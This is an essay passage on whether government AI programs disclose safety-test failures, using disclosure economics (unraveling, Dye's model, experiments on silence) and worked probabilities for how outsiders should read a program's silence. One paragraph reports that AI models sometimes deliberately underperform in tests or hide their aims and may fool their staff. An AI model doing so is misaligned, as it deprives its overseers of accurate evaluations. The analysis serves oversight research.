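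A civilian program outside a race would have fewer military details to protect and less to lose from a delay. The workshop's participants thought a civilian department, such as the Department of Energy, was slightly more likely to control a government-led project than the military or the intelligence agencies were. But they also saw the threat from China as a main reason for starting one, and a civilian program under that pressure would probably behave more like the one in the top row.

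The figures for one-party states are based mainly on the Soviet reactors, where one ministry withheld its findings from another. Such states have no independent legislature or courts, and journalists who print a leak can go to prison. But the ruling party can send inspectors into any laboratory, and the laboratory can't withhold documents from them as "predecisional". The leaders of an AI program there might fear the party more than an American manager fears Congress. That fear could lead them to report failures faster or to hide them better, and the 70% estimate is based on the assumption that hiding is somewhat more common. Nobody appears to have compared how often different kinds of state hide failures like these. According to The Cairo Review, China and the United States are both increasing their oversight of AI, but neither has yet taken full control of its laboratories.

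Secrecy laws alone are a poor guide to what an agency will do. Britain gives officials who reveal classified wrongdoing no public-interest defence, yet AISI published its own mistakes within a week. AISI exists to find and explain problems with AI, so a bad result helps to justify its existence, even if AISI partly caused it. The same result would be an argument for closing a program that exists to win an AI race.

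### What outsiders can infer from silence

Most people will never see a state AI program's test results, so they have to decide what the program's silence means. Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign about the product.

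Suppose ten AI programs have safety scores from 1 to 10, one program at each score, and each can publish its score or stay silent. If all of them stay silent, an outsider assumes the average, 5.5. The programs scoring 6 or more would look safer if they published, so they do. The outsider now knows that the silent programs score between 1 and 5 and assumes an average of 3, so the programs with 4 and 5 publish as well. For the same reason, the program with 3 publishes next, then the program with 2, until only the worst is silent and everyone knows its score anyway. This argument is usually called "unraveling", and *Silence is Safest* (2018) presents it starting from the firm with the best news.

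The result holds only if the outsider knows that the program has a score and would believe a published one, and if publishing carries no expense or penalty. In a secret program, all of these conditions may fail. Officials may classify good scores along with bad ones, and staff who publish either could be prosecuted. *Silence is Safest* adds another obstacle, that a sender may not know what its audience wants to hear. A program might not be able to guess whether a committee would respond to a worrying result by funding safety research or by demanding that the program be shut down.

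*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why company managers keep quiet even about facts that would be of no use to a competitor. A silent manager may have nothing to disclose, so outsiders can't assume the worst. Suppose each of the ten programs has only a 50% chance of having run the test. Nearly every program published in the earlier argument, but now only those that scored 5 or more do. Those that scored 4 or less stay silent, and an outsider can't tell them from programs that never ran the test. The outsider's best guess for a silent program's score is about 4.6, which is a little below average but well above the worst programs' actual scores.

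The innocent explanation for a program's silence, that its staff don't know about a failure, is especially believable for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that models sometimes deliberately underperform in tests or hide their aims, so they might have fooled the staff. The program would then not be concealing anything, but a fault the staff haven't detected may be more dangerous than one they are hiding.

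People also tend to be more trusting than these models assume. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player had private information and another had to guess it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly learned how their guesses had turned out. Citizens judging a secret program get such feedback perhaps once in several decades, when an archive opens.

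Selective disclosure can mislead as much as silence does. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace model's projected lifetime cost. A careful customer would ask why the salesman chose that chart. A legislator could likewise ask why a program chose to announce that its AI model obeyed a restriction in 499 of 500 tests.

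The reassurance an outsider can take from the program's silence depends mainly on how often the program discloses its failures. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the program found a serious failure this year. Out of 1,000 such years, 300 would have a failure and 700 would not. If the program discloses 80% of its failures, it keeps 60 of the 300 secret. That leaves 760 years in which it discloses nothing, and it is hiding a failure in 60 of them, or about 8%. After a year of silence, the outsider's estimate should therefore fall from 30% to about 8%.

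If the program discloses only 5% of its failures, 285 of the 300 stay secret. That leaves 985 silent years, and a failure occurred in about 29% of them, so silence lowers the estimate by only one percentage point. The middle figures in the first table imply that researchers would hear of about 24% of the failures within a year. Silence would then lower the estimate to roughly 25%.

These calculations assume that the program publishes nothing in a good year. Suppose instead that it announces a clean result in 90% of its good years and still discloses only 5% of its failures. Then 70 of the 700 good years and 285 of the 300 bad years are silent, so about 80% of silent years conceal a failure. This is close to what Grossman and Milgrom described. A program that regularly published its good results would make its silences alarming, so its managers might prefer to publish nothing.

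Outsiders should distinguish between a program that publishes nothing and one that withholds only some results. CAISI stopped publishing all its model reviews in June, so the lack of a review is almost no evidence about any particular model. If a state program had published summaries for four models in a row and then released a fifth model without one, a legislator would have good reason to ask for the missing summary first.
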